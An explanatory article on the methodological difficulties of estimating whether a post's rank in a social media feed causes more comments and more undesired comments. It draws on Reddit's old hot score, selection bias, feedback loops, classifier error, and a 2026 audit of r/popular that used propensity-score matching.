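# Does a higher rank in a social media feed cause more engagement and worse behaviour? What observational studies can and cannot show

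## How ranked feeds work and what a rank effect would be

A social media feed is a list of posts that a platform puts in order for its users, usually by computing a score for each post and showing the highest score first. A post's rank is its place in the list. Rank 1 is the top, and "higher" always means nearer the top. Posts at high ranks get more engagement (clicks, votes, comments and shares) and more replies that are toxic or break a community's rules. Their position may cause this, but platforms also choose posts for the top slots largely because people are already reacting to them, so much the same pattern could appear even if position had no effect. Telling the two explanations apart requires a clear account of what a feed does and what "the effect of rank" means.

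### From a pool of posts to an order

A ranking system scores a pool of candidate posts, sorts them by score, and repeats the process as new votes and posts come in. Much of the research uses Reddit, a discussion site made up of communities called subreddits, each with its own rules and unpaid moderators. Users submit posts, vote them up or down, and comment on them. The Citizens and Technology (CAT) Lab at Cornell University recorded Reddit's rankings every two minutes for its *COVID-19 reddit Algo-Tracker* (2020) and described them as built from upvotes, downvotes, the age of the post "and maybe other data".

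The weight a ranking gives to factors such as votes and age can greatly affect how long posts stay near the top. In the three days to 2 June 2020, pandemic-related posts that reached Reddit's top 100 stayed there for an average of 4.8 hours under the HOT ranking, which lowers posts as they age, and 13.6 hours under TOP, which counts votes over a set period.

Many platforms now also include a prediction in the score. A model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely a given user is to click, like or comment on a post, and a high estimate raises the post's rank. *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement* (Moehring, 2023) links this practice to advertising, which rewards platforms for promoting the posts their users are most likely to act on.

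Because the prediction depends on the user, the feed is personalised. Two people who open the app at the same moment see different lists, and the same post can be at rank 2 for one and rank 200 for the other. Reddit's home feed works this way. In late October 2026, the company began splitting it into two tabs, For You and Following (Oberoi, *Reddit is taking a page out of TikTok's book*, 2026). For You mixes posts from communities the user has joined with recommendations, and Following leaves out the recommendations.

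A trending feed shows widely popular posts in the same order to everybody, so each post has a single rank at any moment, and one snapshot of the page records it. This makes a trending feed far easier to study than a personalised one, for which outside researchers commonly have to build simulated users and hope that these behave like real ones.

### The old "hot" score

Few platforms publish their formulas. Reddit did until 2017, when it closed its code, and it has disclosed next to nothing about later changes, as Broderick and Bumas noted in *Reddit is quietly changing the way its homepage works* in 2024. The published "hot" score is therefore a historical document. It is still worth working through, because it is exact and because it shows how scores of this family behave. Write u for a post's upvotes minus its downvotes. Then:

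hot score = sign(u) × log10(max(|u|, 1)) − (age in seconds) / 45,000

Here sign(u) is +1 if upvotes outnumber downvotes, −1 if downvotes outnumber upvotes, and 0 if they are equal. The "max" is there only because zero has no logarithm. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes, the first term is the base-ten logarithm of its net votes, so 10 net votes give 1 point, 100 give 2, and 1,000 give 3. The second term subtracts one point for every 45,000 seconds (12.5 hours) of age.

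So a brand-new post with 100 net votes scores 2. A post that is 12.5 hours old has lost a point, and needs 1,000 net votes to draw level. At 25 hours it needs 10,000. In general, an older post ties with a newer one when

(net votes of older post) / (net votes of newer post) = 10^(age gap in hours / 12.5)

An age gap of one hour calls for about 20% more votes. Doubling a post's net votes buys it roughly three and three-quarter hours.

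The logarithm makes early votes precious, since going from 1 net vote to 10 is worth as much as going from 10 to 100. There is a less obvious consequence too. All posts age at the same speed, so the age gap between any two of them never changes. Once both are in the list, one can overtake the other only when somebody votes. Under this formula engagement comes first and rank follows, which is the root of the difficulty in treating rank as a cause. (A single vote can also be enough to swap two neighbours with nearly equal scores, an abrupt jump that some natural experiments exploit.)

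The formula doesn't account for the number of comments or how civil they are. Reddit's current ranking method probably does count comments.

### r/popular, and whether it still exists

r/popular is Reddit's main trending feed. According to Chan, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, its pool takes in nearly all communities that consent to appear, minus some groups such as those for adult content. Its order rests on a "hot" score plus some measures of post and discussion quality. They think the score draws on recency, the rate of new comments and votes, but "likely" is as far as an outsider can go. The order is the same for all users, with or without an account. It also changes constantly: in their sample, from March 2022 to February 2023, posts spent about 6.1 hours in the top 100 and about 7.5 minutes at any one rank before moving to another.

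Some reports since then give the impression that r/popular no longer exists. They trace back to December 2025, when Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, wrote in *Beyond the Front Page of the Internet* that "r/popular sucks" and that the company was moving away from it. He complained that the feed shows what Reddit's most active users like rather than what is popular on Reddit. Reddit committed only to stop showing r/popular to new users and to drop it from the app's core feeds for anyone who did not read it regularly. The Express Tribune's *Reddit plans to retire r/popular in favor of personalized feeds* (2025) has "retire" in its headline but describes a plan to phase the feed out as a default.

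In April 2026 Reddit withdrew r/all, a sister feed of r/popular with fewer filters, though it survives on the old version of the site. Reddit told users that "Trending content remains available via r/popular", in a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Reddit is closing down its unfiltered r/all page of trending posts*, but a spokesperson added that future changes might involve r/popular too. One such change came in May, when people using the app's anonymous mode began to land on a general home feed instead of r/popular. Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the June changelog, which lists this change, and others from March to October. None of these changelogs lists the withdrawal of r/popular. The evidence for November 2026 is second-hand. According to MythOS (2026), a personal reference site, Reddit's help centre still described r/popular and listed it in the app's menu.

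As far as outsiders can tell, r/popular still existed in late 2026, but it was no longer the default feed and people had to seek it out. Chan and colleagues audited it when it was a default feed with a large, mixed audience, and the people who scroll it today may well be a more committed group. Repeating the audit will also be harder. Chan and colleagues collected their snapshots through Reddit's public data interface. According to changelogs gathered by Releasebot, the remaining public access ends in March 2027, with apps and bots moving to Reddit's own developer platform.

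### What "the effect of rank" means

Suppose that a post at noon on a Tuesday would receive 50 comments in the next ten minutes if it were shown at rank 1, and 40 if it were shown at rank 2. These two numbers are its potential outcomes. The position effect is the difference between them, with everything except rank held equal. Here, showing the post at rank 1 instead of rank 2 adds ten comments, or 25%.

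Researchers can observe only one of the two numbers. If the post was at rank 1 at noon, the 40 comments it would have received at rank 2 are a counterfactual, and researchers have to estimate them. The post that was actually at rank 2 is the obvious stand-in but a poor one, because it is a different post and whatever put it at rank 2 may also affect how many comments it gets. Every method in this field, from statistical matching to random assignment, is a way of finding a better stand-in. In practice the result is an average over many posts, since no method recovers the effect for a single one.

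The definition leaves open which ranks are compared and over what period, so a careful study has to specify both. Moving from rank 2 to rank 1 may not have the same effect as moving from rank 50 to rank 49. Over ten minutes, the effect depends mostly on who happens to scroll past, but over a day it also includes feedback, because extra votes earned at the top help the post stay there. The definition also concerns only one post. If a post gains ten comments by moving up, the post it pushed down may have lost some, so a large position effect is compatible with no change in the total number of comments on the site.

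The simplest model of how position could work has two steps. A user must first see the post, and then decide whether to do anything about it:

chance of engagement at rank r = chance that a user sees a post at rank r × chance that a user who sees it engages

Rank affects only the first factor, the probability that a user sees the post. The second depends on the post and the user. Moehring's model of commenting uses this assumption, with users who see a post commenting or not according to their own tastes. The probability of seeing a post surely falls further down the page. CAT Lab noted that people typically have to scroll to see more than three or four posts.

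The second factor may also depend on rank, which the model does not allow for. Chan and colleagues cite Joachims and colleagues (2017), who found that people using Google clicked on highly ranked links regardless of their quality, because they trusted the ranking. If readers of a feed likewise treat rank 1 as a recommendation, position affects both whether they see a post and how they respond to it. The two-step model is best treated as a baseline, and it is useful partly because departures from it are informative.

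### Four questions that need separate answers

Arguments about feeds and bad behaviour tend to run four questions together:

1. Does a higher rank raise engagement?
2. Does it raise the number of undesired comments, meaning comments that a classifier labels toxic or that moderators removed?
3. Does it raise the undesired share, meaning undesired comments as a proportion of all comments?
4. Does the ranking algorithm favour undesirable content in the first place?

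The two-step model shows how far apart the second and third can be. Suppose 10,000 people open a feed, 80% of them see the post at rank 1, and 10% get as far as rank 30. Of those who see a post, 2% comment, and one comment in ten is undesired. (All these figures are invented.)

| The same post, shown at | Comments | Undesired comments | Undesired share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 30 | 20 | 2 | 10% |
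| Rank 1, with the same kind of readers | 160 | 16 | 10% |
| Rank 1, with more hostile readers | 160 | 32 | 20% |

In the middle row, undesired comments rise eightfold, but their share of all comments is no higher than it was at rank 30. A moderator would notice the sixteen undesired comments and could accurately report that reaching the top had brought much more abuse. For the share to change, something besides exposure has to change, most likely the audience. Broderick and Bumas describe how a post from a small community that reaches the top of r/all can bring in many newcomers who don't know the community. People might also write differently in a crowded thread than in a quiet one. The measurement might change too. If moderators watch busy threads more closely, they will remove a larger share of the comments, and the measured share of undesired comments will rise even though nobody has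 behaved any worse.

The fourth question concerns the reverse effect, that of a post's content on its rank. An algorithm can favour hostile content even if its formula has no term for hostility. If the score rewards a fast flow of comments, and quarrels produce comments, quarrelsome threads will rise. Critics usually mean this when they accuse platforms of promoting outrage for profit. A position effect, however large, is not evidence for it, because a feed could fill its top ranks with entirely harmless posts and still multiply the number of bad comments under each.

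The answers can also differ in practice. Chan and colleagues found that posts nearer the top of r/popular received more undesired comments, but this increase was in line with a broader rise in commenting. They found no significant evidence that a larger share of undesired comments helped a post stay on the feed longer.

Which of these is true affects how moderators can best respond. The number of undesired comments determines their workload, so if only the number rises, a community needs more moderators when one of its posts becomes popular. If the share rises because outsiders behave worse, it makes more sense to restrict the outsiders. Reddit's Crowd Control setting already does this by collapsing or filtering comments from people who are not yet trusted members of a community.

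Engagement helps platforms sell advertising, but advertisers dislike appearing beside low-quality material. Moehring treats balancing engagement and quality as a problem for the ranking algorithm. If the undesired share does not depend on rank, moving a contentious post down the page will reduce the abuse under it only by reducing discussion in about the same proportion.

Regulators have mostly targeted personalisation. Moehring notes that the European Union's Digital Services Act lets users opt out of personalised recommendations. Bills in the United States have proposed similar rules. A user who opts out still sees posts in some order. A trending feed like r/popular shows everyone the same list, so there is no personalisation to switch off, and any position effect would remain.

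## Why posts near the top differ from posts lower down

Suppose an analyst has a large archive of a trending feed. The analyst averages the comments posts received while they were at rank 1, does the same for rank 2, and subtracts. The result mixes two quantities. Write Y(1) and Y(2) for a post's potential outcomes at ranks 1 and 2, counted in comments over the next ten minutes. Then:

observed gap = effect of rank + selection bias

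effect of rank = average of Y(1) − Y(2), among the posts that were at rank 1

selection bias = average of Y(2) among the posts at rank 1 − average of Y(2) among the posts at rank 2

*The Experimental Ideal*, a textbook chapter on causal inference, splits the difference between two groups' averages into an effect term and a selection term by adding and subtracting a counterfactual average. Here, that average is how the rank 1 posts would have done at rank 2. The effect term is the average effect of position for posts that actually reached rank 1, which may differ from the effect for an average post. The selection term is the gap that would remain if both sets of posts were at rank 2, and it is zero only if they would do equally well there.

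### Latent quality

On a feed that rewards engagement, posts near the top would attract more comments than posts lower down even if both were shown at the same rank, because whatever makes a post attract comments also moves it up the list. Moehring calls this trait "latent commentability", which is a better name than "quality" because a post can also attract comments by making people angry. This difference between posts makes the selection term positive, so the raw gap in comments overstates the effect of rank.

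In an invented example, the top two slots always hold one heated post and one calm post. In ten minutes at rank 2, the heated post draws 10 comments and the calm one draws 4. Moving either post to rank 1 multiplies its comments by 1.4. The feed gives rank 1 to the heated post 80% of the time, so rank 1 averages 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 5.6 = 12.3 comments and rank 2 averages 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2. Rank 1 therefore averages 137% more comments than rank 2, although the move itself increases a post's comments by only 40%.

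If the posts at rank 1 had been shown at rank 2, they would have averaged 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 comments. Rank therefore accounts for 3.5 of the 7.1-comment gap (12.3 − 8.8), and selection accounts for the other 3.6 (8.8 − 5.2).

Now suppose 25% of replies to heated posts and 15% of replies to calm posts are undesired, whatever the rank. Rank then has no effect on a post's undesired share, but the overall share is still higher at the top because more of the replies there are to heated posts. The table compares the feed's own ordering with one in which a coin toss decides which post goes first.

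| | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Apparent effect of rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feed favours the heated post** | | | |
| Comments | 12.3 | 5.2 | +137% |
| Undesired comments | 2.97 | 0.98 | +203% |
| Undesired share | 24.1% | 18.8% | about 5 points higher |
| **Random order** | | | |
| Comments | 9.8 | 7.0 | +40% |
| Undesired comments | 2.17 | 1.55 | +40% |
| Undesired share | 22.1% | 22.1% | none |

With the coin toss, each rank holds heated posts half the time, so the selection term is zero and the gap between ranks equals the true effect of 40%. Undesired comments also rise by 40%, like all the others. The gain is 2.8 comments here and was 3.5 for the posts the feed had favoured, because a 40% increase adds more comments to a post that draws more. The invented figures are plausible, since in Reddit's news communities Moehring's raw gap between ranks 1 and 2 works out at about 144%, against a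 causal estimate of about 44%.

The direction of the bias in the undesired share depends on what the ranking rewards. If quarrels attract comments and comments raise a post's rank, the share will look too high at the top. If the feed ranks hostile threads lower, as r/popular's quality measures may do, it will look too low there.

An analyst who knew which posts were heated could compare heated posts only with each other and get the right answer, 14 against 10. Researchers use matching and regression to attempt this with characteristics they can record, such as community, format and audience size. But two posts can be the same on all of these and still differ in how much people want to reply. *Causal Estimation of Position Bias in Recommender Systems Using Marketplace Instruments* (2022) points out that methods that reweight items by their estimated chance of getting a given position cannot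 correct for unmeasured factors, the most important of which is an item's relevance to the user. Adjusting for measurable characteristics will usually reduce the bias, but by an unknown amount.

### The feedback loop

One way round latent quality is to follow the same post as it moves, so that each post serves as its own comparison. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, did this for Reddit and for Hacker News, a link-sharing site for programmers. The basic model gives each article one number for its own appeal and each position one number for its visibility, and multiplies them to predict the votes in a ten-minute interval:

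expected votes = exp(position effect + article effect)

The article effect accounts for anything constant about an article. A problem remains because posts do not change rank at random. They move because something about them has just changed, most often that people have started or stopped reacting to them.

New comments raise a post's rank within minutes, and the higher rank then brings more comments. On r/popular, Chan and colleagues found that recent activity predicted a rise in rank and that a higher rank was associated with faster commenting. Comparing posts at a single moment therefore overestimates the effect of rank, because part of the association comes from comments raising rank. Following a single post over time can underestimate the effect. Suppose a thread at rank 10 gets a chance burst of replies, rises to rank 5, and then returns to its usual pace. The "before" period includes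 the burst, so the gain from the move looks too small or disappears.

The loop also magnifies chance differences in starting position. Stoddard picked out articles that entered Hacker News's main ranking with exactly three upvotes, within half an hour of submission. Whether such an article started on the first page depended on the scores and ages of the other articles at that moment. Those that started on the first page finished with a median score of 35, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third. Final totals are therefore a poor measure of the effect of rank over ten minutes, because they reflect all the later votes and positions that followed from the first one. On personalised feeds, the loop also runs through the prediction model, because platforms retrain their models on the behaviour of people who have already seen the recommendations. *How Algorithmic Confounding in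 Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) calls this "algorithmic confounding".

Early abuse can increase the undesired share of later comments. In an experiment with 667 participants, *Anyone Can Become a Troll* (2017) placed either three hostile comments or three harmless ones at the start of a discussion of a political article. Among people who had just done well on an easy quiz, 35% of comments were trolling after the harmless opening and 47% after the hostile one. Among people who had just failed a hard quiz, the figures were 49% and 68%. A post that attracted abuse early, in its home community, may therefore keep attracting it at rank 1 for reasons unrelated to its rank. If early abuse also lengthens the thread and helps it climb, the undesired share at the top will look like an effect of position.

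### Outside events, age and the clock

An event outside the site, such as a goal in a cup final or the death of a celebrity, prompts people to comment and also moves the relevant post up the feed. *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* (Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues, 2023) uses the Super Bowl as an example. Someone who tweets its hashtag may have seen it in Twitter's list of trending topics, but may instead have seen a friend's tweet or be watching the game. The paper cites one estimate that 29% of the information on Twitter comes from outside the site. Such events bias the estimated effect on engagement upward. Following the same post over time does not remove this bias, because the event changes the post's appeal partway through. The event can also change the undesired share, which might rise after an election result and perhaps fall after news of a rescued dog.

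A post near the top of r/popular is often also near the top of its own community and of many members' home feeds, and it gets readers from all of these places. An analyst who attributes every comment to the r/popular rank will overstate that rank's effect. Moving a post up within its community also moves it up in members' home feeds, and Moehring handles this milder version of the problem by defining the effect to include both.

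A "hot" ranking lowers posts as they age. Older posts also attract less interest, because the news grows stale and regular visitors have already commented. Where the top posts are the freshest, age therefore inflates the apparent effect of rank. But posts also need time to collect votes, so on a feed that ranks by votes over a whole day, the top posts may be older than those below them, with threads already past their peak. Age then biases the estimate downward. In the r/popular sample, a post twice as old as another gained about 13% fewer acceptable comments over the next two minutes, with the other measured features held equal. So an age gap of a few hours can matter as much as a modest position effect.

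Time of day is easier to control for. All the posts in one snapshot of a trending feed are observed at the same time, so comparing ranks within a snapshot holds time of day constant. The problem returns when a study pools snapshots or follows a post through the day. If a post climbs from breakfast to early evening, its audience grows as well, and the study attributes the extra traffic to its higher rank. The study underestimates the effect of rank when a post reaches the top at two in the morning, because few people are online.

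Behaviour also varies with the time of day. *Anyone Can Become a Troll* also analysed 16.5 million comments on CNN.com, where the proportion that readers flagged as abusive was lowest in the morning and highest in the evening, with a weekly peak on Mondays. If posts tend to reach the top in the evening, the undesired share at the top will look too high. The bias is probably slight, because the flagged proportion for the same users was 4.1% between 6 am and noon and 4.3% between 11 pm and 5 am.

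### Posts that never reached the feed

An archive of a trending feed contains only posts that reached the feed. During Stoddard's two weeks of data collection, users submitted about 5,000 articles to Hacker News, and only 1,500 reached the main ranking. Stoddard also cites an estimate that more than half of all links on Reddit receive at most one upvote. Chan and colleagues recorded the top 100 posts of r/popular, so we can use their data to compare posts at rank 5 and rank 95, but not to compare posts at rank 95 with those that never made the top 100, which is the difference most people who post care about.

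Restricting the sample also distorts comparisons inside it. A post can reach the top 100 because it is very appealing, or because its first readers happened to be online at the right moment. Even if appeal and lucky timing are unrelated among all submissions, they are negatively related among posts in the top 100, because a post that got there without lucky timing must have been appealing. This is collider bias, in which two causes of the same result become associated when a study includes only cases with that result. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) warns that the choice of sample can introduce this bias even if no one adds a control variable, as when a study of education and wages includes only people who have jobs.

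The direction of this bias is hard to predict in general, but near the bottom of the feed it probably makes the position effect look too small. A weak post at rank 98 soon drops out of the top 100, while one that draws replies stays and appears in more snapshots. The posts recorded at low ranks are therefore more appealing than a random post placed there would be. Their higher comment counts narrow the measured gap between low ranks and the top.

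### Competition from neighbouring posts

A post's rank depends on how its score compares with those of the other posts available at that moment, so the same post might be first in the feed on a quiet Sunday and ninth during an election. Those other posts also compete with it for attention.

*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes a "cascade" model of search results, in which a user reads down the list from the top and stops at the first item worth clicking. An item's chance of a click therefore depends on everything above it. Suppose 30 out of 100 readers stop at a heated post and 10 stop at a calm one. The post at rank 2 then has 70 readers left if the post above it is heated, and 90 if it is calm. Since heated posts usually hold rank 1, the post below gets less engagement than its position alone would cause, and the raw gap overstates the effect of position. The model suits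 search, where one good answer ends the task, better than a feed, where people often keep scrolling. In a feed, a lively top post might even keep people reading, which would make the raw gap too small. Chan and colleagues name surrounding posts as one factor missing from their models.

Causal methods usually assume that one subject's outcome does not depend on anyone else's treatment, which *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022) calls non-interference. This assumption cannot hold exactly in a ranked list, because a post can rise only by moving another down.

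### Controlling for recent comments

An obvious way to deal with these confounders is to compare posts that are equally active. Two posts with the same number of comments in the last ten minutes are presumably about equally appealing, equally topical and equally far through their lives. Recent commenting is therefore one of the best proxies for these confounders, but it also depends on the rank each post held while the comments came in.

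The earlier example illustrates the problem, with rank 1 still multiplying a post's comments by 1.4. In each row below, the analyst takes a post now at rank 1 and another now at rank 2 with the same number of recent comments, and compares how many comments each receives over the next ten minutes.

| Where the two posts were for the last ten minutes | Recent comments on each | Next, at rank 1 | Next, at rank 2 | Apparent effect |
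|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both where they are now | 14 | 14 | 14 | 0% |
| Both at rank 2 | 10 | 14 | 10 | 40% |
| In each other's places | 14 | 19.6 | 10 | 96% |

When neither post has moved, the post at rank 2 must be more appealing to have matched the 14 comments of the post at rank 1, and its extra appeal exactly hides the effect of rank. When the two have just traded places, the post now at rank 1 is more appealing because it earned its 14 comments at rank 2, and the effect of rank looks more than twice as large as it is. Controlling for recent comments works only if both posts had the same rank while they were collecting them. Posts on r/popular moved less often near the top, so the most common case there is likely to be that neither post has moved, and the control will tend to understate the effect of rank.

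Stoddard added each article's current score to the model, which improved its predictions slightly. But in two communities, r/news and r/pics, the estimates then implied that positions 200 to 300 received more views than the top 50. An article's score depends mostly on its earlier positions, and Stoddard concluded that the score term had apparently absorbed the effect of position. Stoddard therefore dropped the term for those two communities.

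The same problem arises in medicine. *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* describes HIV care before 2016, when doctors began antiretroviral therapy once a patient's count of CD4 immune cells fell below a threshold. Treatment then raised the count, and both affected the patient's health. Igelström and colleagues give two reasons why ordinary adjustment fails in such cases. Holding an intermediate variable such as the CD4 count fixed blocks any part of the effect that passes through it, and can also create a spurious link between the treatment and unmeasured causes of the outcome, through the collider bias already described. *Post-treatment problems* (2025) illustrates both with an evaluation of a policing scheme that looks only at the districts where the scheme was well run.

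Leaving out recent comments doesn't solve the problem either, because latent quality and outside events then bias the estimate again. *Regression-with-residuals Estimation of Marginal Effects* (2018) explains that a confounder influenced by earlier treatment causes bias whether researchers adjust for it in the usual way or ignore it. Statisticians have developed G-methods for this situation, which model the sequence of treatments and confounders step by step. These methods still need a measurement of every important confounder at every step, so they can separate the effects of past rank and past comments but cannot adjust for a post's unrecorded appeal.

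### Errors in counting undesired comments

Classifiers and removal records both have errors, so researchers can't count undesired comments perfectly. Everything so far would apply even without these errors.

If a classifier makes the same errors at every rank, it shrinks differences in the share:

measured share = false-alarm rate + (detection rate − false-alarm rate) × true share

If a classifier catches 70% of undesired comments and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will flag 21.3% of comments when the true share is 25%, and 14.8% when the true share is 15%. The measured gap is then 6.5 percentage points instead of 10.

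Classification errors that differ between ranks are worse, because they can create a gap where none exists. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) tested Perspective, a toxicity classifier, on 448,000 hand-labelled news comments. Perspective agreed with the human labels 92% of the time, but it too often labelled comments toxic when they mentioned the writer's race or ethnicity. A regression using Perspective's labels showed a small negative link between a comment's likes and its toxicity, while one using the human labels showed no detectable link. If the top of a feed attracts arguments about identity, a classifier with this fault will overstate the share of undesired comments there.

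The r/popular audit used a classifier from *Investigating toxicity changes of cross-community redditors from 2 billion posts and comments* (Almerekhi, Kwak and Jansen, 2022). Its accuracy is about 91%, but a program that flagged nothing would have been right roughly 86% of the time, because that share of the labelled comments was harmless. The human raters agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.48 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They rated comments from a single community, r/AskReddit, though the classifier's developers showed that it also worked on other large communities.

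Removal records have a different weakness, since they reflect the behaviour of moderators as well as commenters. *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024) found that about 80% of the actions in public moderation logs were comment removals, so counting removals captures the main form of enforcement. Like Chan and colleagues, it detects removals by looking for archived comments whose text has been replaced by a removal notice. That notice appears only if the moderators, or their bots, acted before the archive saved the comment. According to *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019), moderators deal with most violations within 24 hours, which leaves plenty of time for the archive to save the original first. A removal count from such an archive therefore partly measures how quickly moderators act. The measured share of removed comments at rank 1 is inflated if moderators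 watch busy threads more closely, but deflated if they get too many comments to keep up with.

The choice of measure for bad behaviour can matter more than any plausible effect of rank. In the CNN.com data, readers flagged 3.5% of comments, while moderators deleted 23%, often by removing whole discussions, including innocent remarks.

### What a large sample cures

Feed archives are enormous, but their size reduces only random error. With a hundred snapshots of the heated and calm posts, an analyst might estimate the advantage of rank 1 at 90% or at 200%. With a million snapshots, the estimate would still be wrong, but it would settle very close to 137%.

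*The Experimental Ideal* gives a classic example from an American health survey in which people rated their health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). The average rating was 2.79 among the 7,774 people who had spent a night in hospital in the past year and 2.07 among the 90,049 who had not. The difference is almost 59 times its standard error, which is too large to be due to chance. But it doesn't show that hospitals make people ill, because people go to hospital when they are already sick.

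The number of posts in an archive is also, for many purposes, a better guide than the number of snapshots to how much independent information it holds. The 1.5 million snapshots in the r/popular analysis come from 10,000 posts, about 155 for each, and a post usually looks much the same two minutes later.

With a large archive, a researcher can compare only posts of the same age, from the same community and in the same minute, and still have enough of them to average. But these comparisons also require what Igelström and colleagues call positivity, which means that every kind of case must have had some chance of receiving each treatment. Another year of snapshots will fill in combinations of post and rank that are missing by chance, but not those that the ranking formula rules out. For example, a day-old post with fifty votes never appears at rank 1 of a busy "hot" feed, so no comparison within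 the archive can show how many comments it would have received there.

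## The Reddit r/popular audit

The most direct study of r/popular is an audit by Jackie Chan, Fred Choi, Koustuv Saha and Eshwar Chandrasekharan of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, published in May 2026 in the proceedings of ICWSM, a conference on social media research. Chan and colleagues used the same archive to study both halves of the feedback loop, how rank affects comments and how comments affect rank.

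### Eleven months of snapshots

From 23 March 2022 to 8 February 2023, a program requested the top 100 posts of r/popular every two minutes. It saved 224,121 copies of the feed, about 97% of what an unbroken run would have produced. These copies contained 134,661 different posts from 1,423 communities. Chan and colleagues stopped at rank 100 because Reddit's data interface returns at most 100 posts per request. To keep the analysis manageable, they drew a random sample of 10,000 posts. The sample covered 694 communities and included 1,548,266 post snapshots. The method extends the group's earlier study of communities whose posts reached the feed.

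The comment text came from Pushshift, a Reddit archive. The toxicity classifier gives each comment a score between 0 and 1 for "slightly toxic" and another for "highly toxic". A comment counted as undesired if either score was above 0.5, or if the archive held a removal notice in place of the text. Because slight toxicity is enough, undesired comments are common, and they made up 18.9% of the thread in a typical snapshot. Because the measure combines toxicity with removals, it could stay flat even if toxicity rose towards the top of the feed while recorded removals fell.

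A typical post in the sample was 8.7 hours old and had 746 comments and a score (upvotes minus downvotes) of about 13,000. In the previous ten minutes it had gained 12 comments and 358 votes. Nearly half of the posts were images.

### Rank and commenting in the regressions

A regression estimates how an outcome varies with one characteristic while holding the others in the model fixed. Here the outcome was the number of comments a post gained before the next snapshot, two minutes later. The model gave every rank its own baseline, so the relationship between rank and commenting could take any shape. Undesired and acceptable comments were estimated separately.

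At rank 1, a post with typical features gained about two acceptable comments every two minutes. The rate fell fairly steadily from rank 2 to rank 80 and then dropped sharply. Chan and colleagues do not explain the drop. Perhaps few readers scroll that far, or perhaps many posts in the last twenty places are about to leave the feed. The regression cannot separate these two explanations.

The mix of comments changed much less. At rank 1, the typical post gained 0.276 undesired comments for each acceptable one, so 21.6% of its new comments were undesired. This ratio fell by 0.064% per rank down the feed. If that is a relative decline, the ratio falls to about 0.259 at rank 100, and the undesired share to 20.6%. A decline of 0.064 percentage points per rank would total more than six points, which does not fit the range of the paper's plot. The decline is statistically significant, but it lowers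 the undesired share by only one percentage point across the whole feed. The ratio may climb more steeply in the top three ranks, but the estimates there are too imprecise to tell.

The table shows the changes associated with a doubling of each feature. The last two columns come from a separate regression that predicted whether a post would rise, fall or stay put in the next two minutes. They show changes in the odds of moving rather than staying put.

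| When this doubles | New acceptable comments | New undesired comments | Odds of rising | Odds of falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments in the last 10 minutes | +61.7% | +63.4% | +7.3% | −4.1% |
| All comments so far | +22.3% | +19.1% | −2.0% | −7.2% |
| Votes in the last 10 minutes | +13.5% | +9.6% | +14.8% | +3.9% |
| Score | −14.0% | −12.2% | −11.6% | +11.0% |
| Undesired share so far | −14.5% | +84.4% | +0.8% (not significant) | −2.7% |

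A thread's past share of undesired comments predicts its future share far better than its rank does. When the past share doubles, the ratio of undesired to acceptable comments among new ones rises by 116%. The slope across all 100 ranks amounts to a change of about 6% in that ratio. Hostile threads tend to stay hostile at any rank, whether because of their topic, their community or early abuse.

The rank baselines themselves are hard to interpret as effects of position, because the regression holds recent comments fixed.

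### Matching posts that rose with posts that did not

To get closer to a causal estimate, Chan and colleagues used propensity-score matching. A propensity score is the probability that a case receives a treatment, here a rise in rank, given its measured characteristics. Suppose two posts each had a 30% chance of rising, judging by their age, rank and comment threads, but only one rose. The measured characteristics don't explain why, so the post that did not rise is a reasonable guide to what would have happened to the other without the rise.

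The procedure for the effect of rank on comments went roughly as follows:

1. They merged each unbroken stay at one rank into a single observation, which runs from one change of rank to the next.
2. They counted an observation as treated if the post had just risen by at least one rank. A stricter version required at least five ranks. Posts that had not risen were the controls.
3. They trained a classifier to estimate the chance of a rise from eight features: the post's age, common word pairs in its title, its rank, its time at that rank, its number of comments, its number of undesired comments, and the rates at which it was gaining each.
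4. They sorted the observations by this estimated chance and cut the list into 100 groups of equal size, called strata.
5. They discarded any stratum with fewer than 200 treated or 200 control observations, and any in which the two sides still differed too much on the eight features. This left 93 strata and 234,510 observations for the one-rank treatment, and 87 strata and 147,283 observations for the five-rank treatment.
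6. They compared treated and control observations within each stratum and averaged the results across strata with a Bayesian model.

For the number of comments, the model in the last step was:

expected comments = time at the rank × exp(stratum baseline + effect × rise)

The variable "rise" is 1 for treated observations and 0 for controls, so exp(effect) is the factor by which a rise multiplies the comment rate. The brackets below show 95% credible intervals. Under the model, the effect has a 95% probability of lying within its interval.

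| | Rise of at least one rank | Rise of at least five ranks |
|---|---|---|
| All comments | +8.00% (5.76 to 10.41) | +10.19% (7.14 to 13.09) |
| Undesired comments | +8.65% (6.29 to 11.18) | +10.74% (7.57 to 13.77) |
| Undesired share | no significant change | no significant change |

The typical post at rank 1 gains about 77 comments an hour, 17 of them undesired. An 8% increase would add about six comments an hour, one or two of them undesired.

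Chan and colleagues treated any effect on the undesired share between −4.8% and +5% as too small to matter. Under their model, the probability that the effect lies in that range is more than 99.98%. These percentages are changes in odds, so for a thread with an undesired share of 18.9%, the range runs from about 18.2% to 19.7%. If the matching succeeded, a rise of a few places changes the undesired share by less than one percentage point, which is a more informative result than a failure to find a difference.

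### The preprint and the published paper

A February 2025 preprint of the audit contained only the regressions. It stressed that posts nearer the top drew a higher proportion of undesired comments, and it recommended causal methods as future work. The May 2026 version added the matching and concluded that rank has no disproportionate effect on undesired comments. But the published introduction still reports that higher posts received "a greater proportion of undesired comments", so readers could take opposite findings from the introduction and the abstract.

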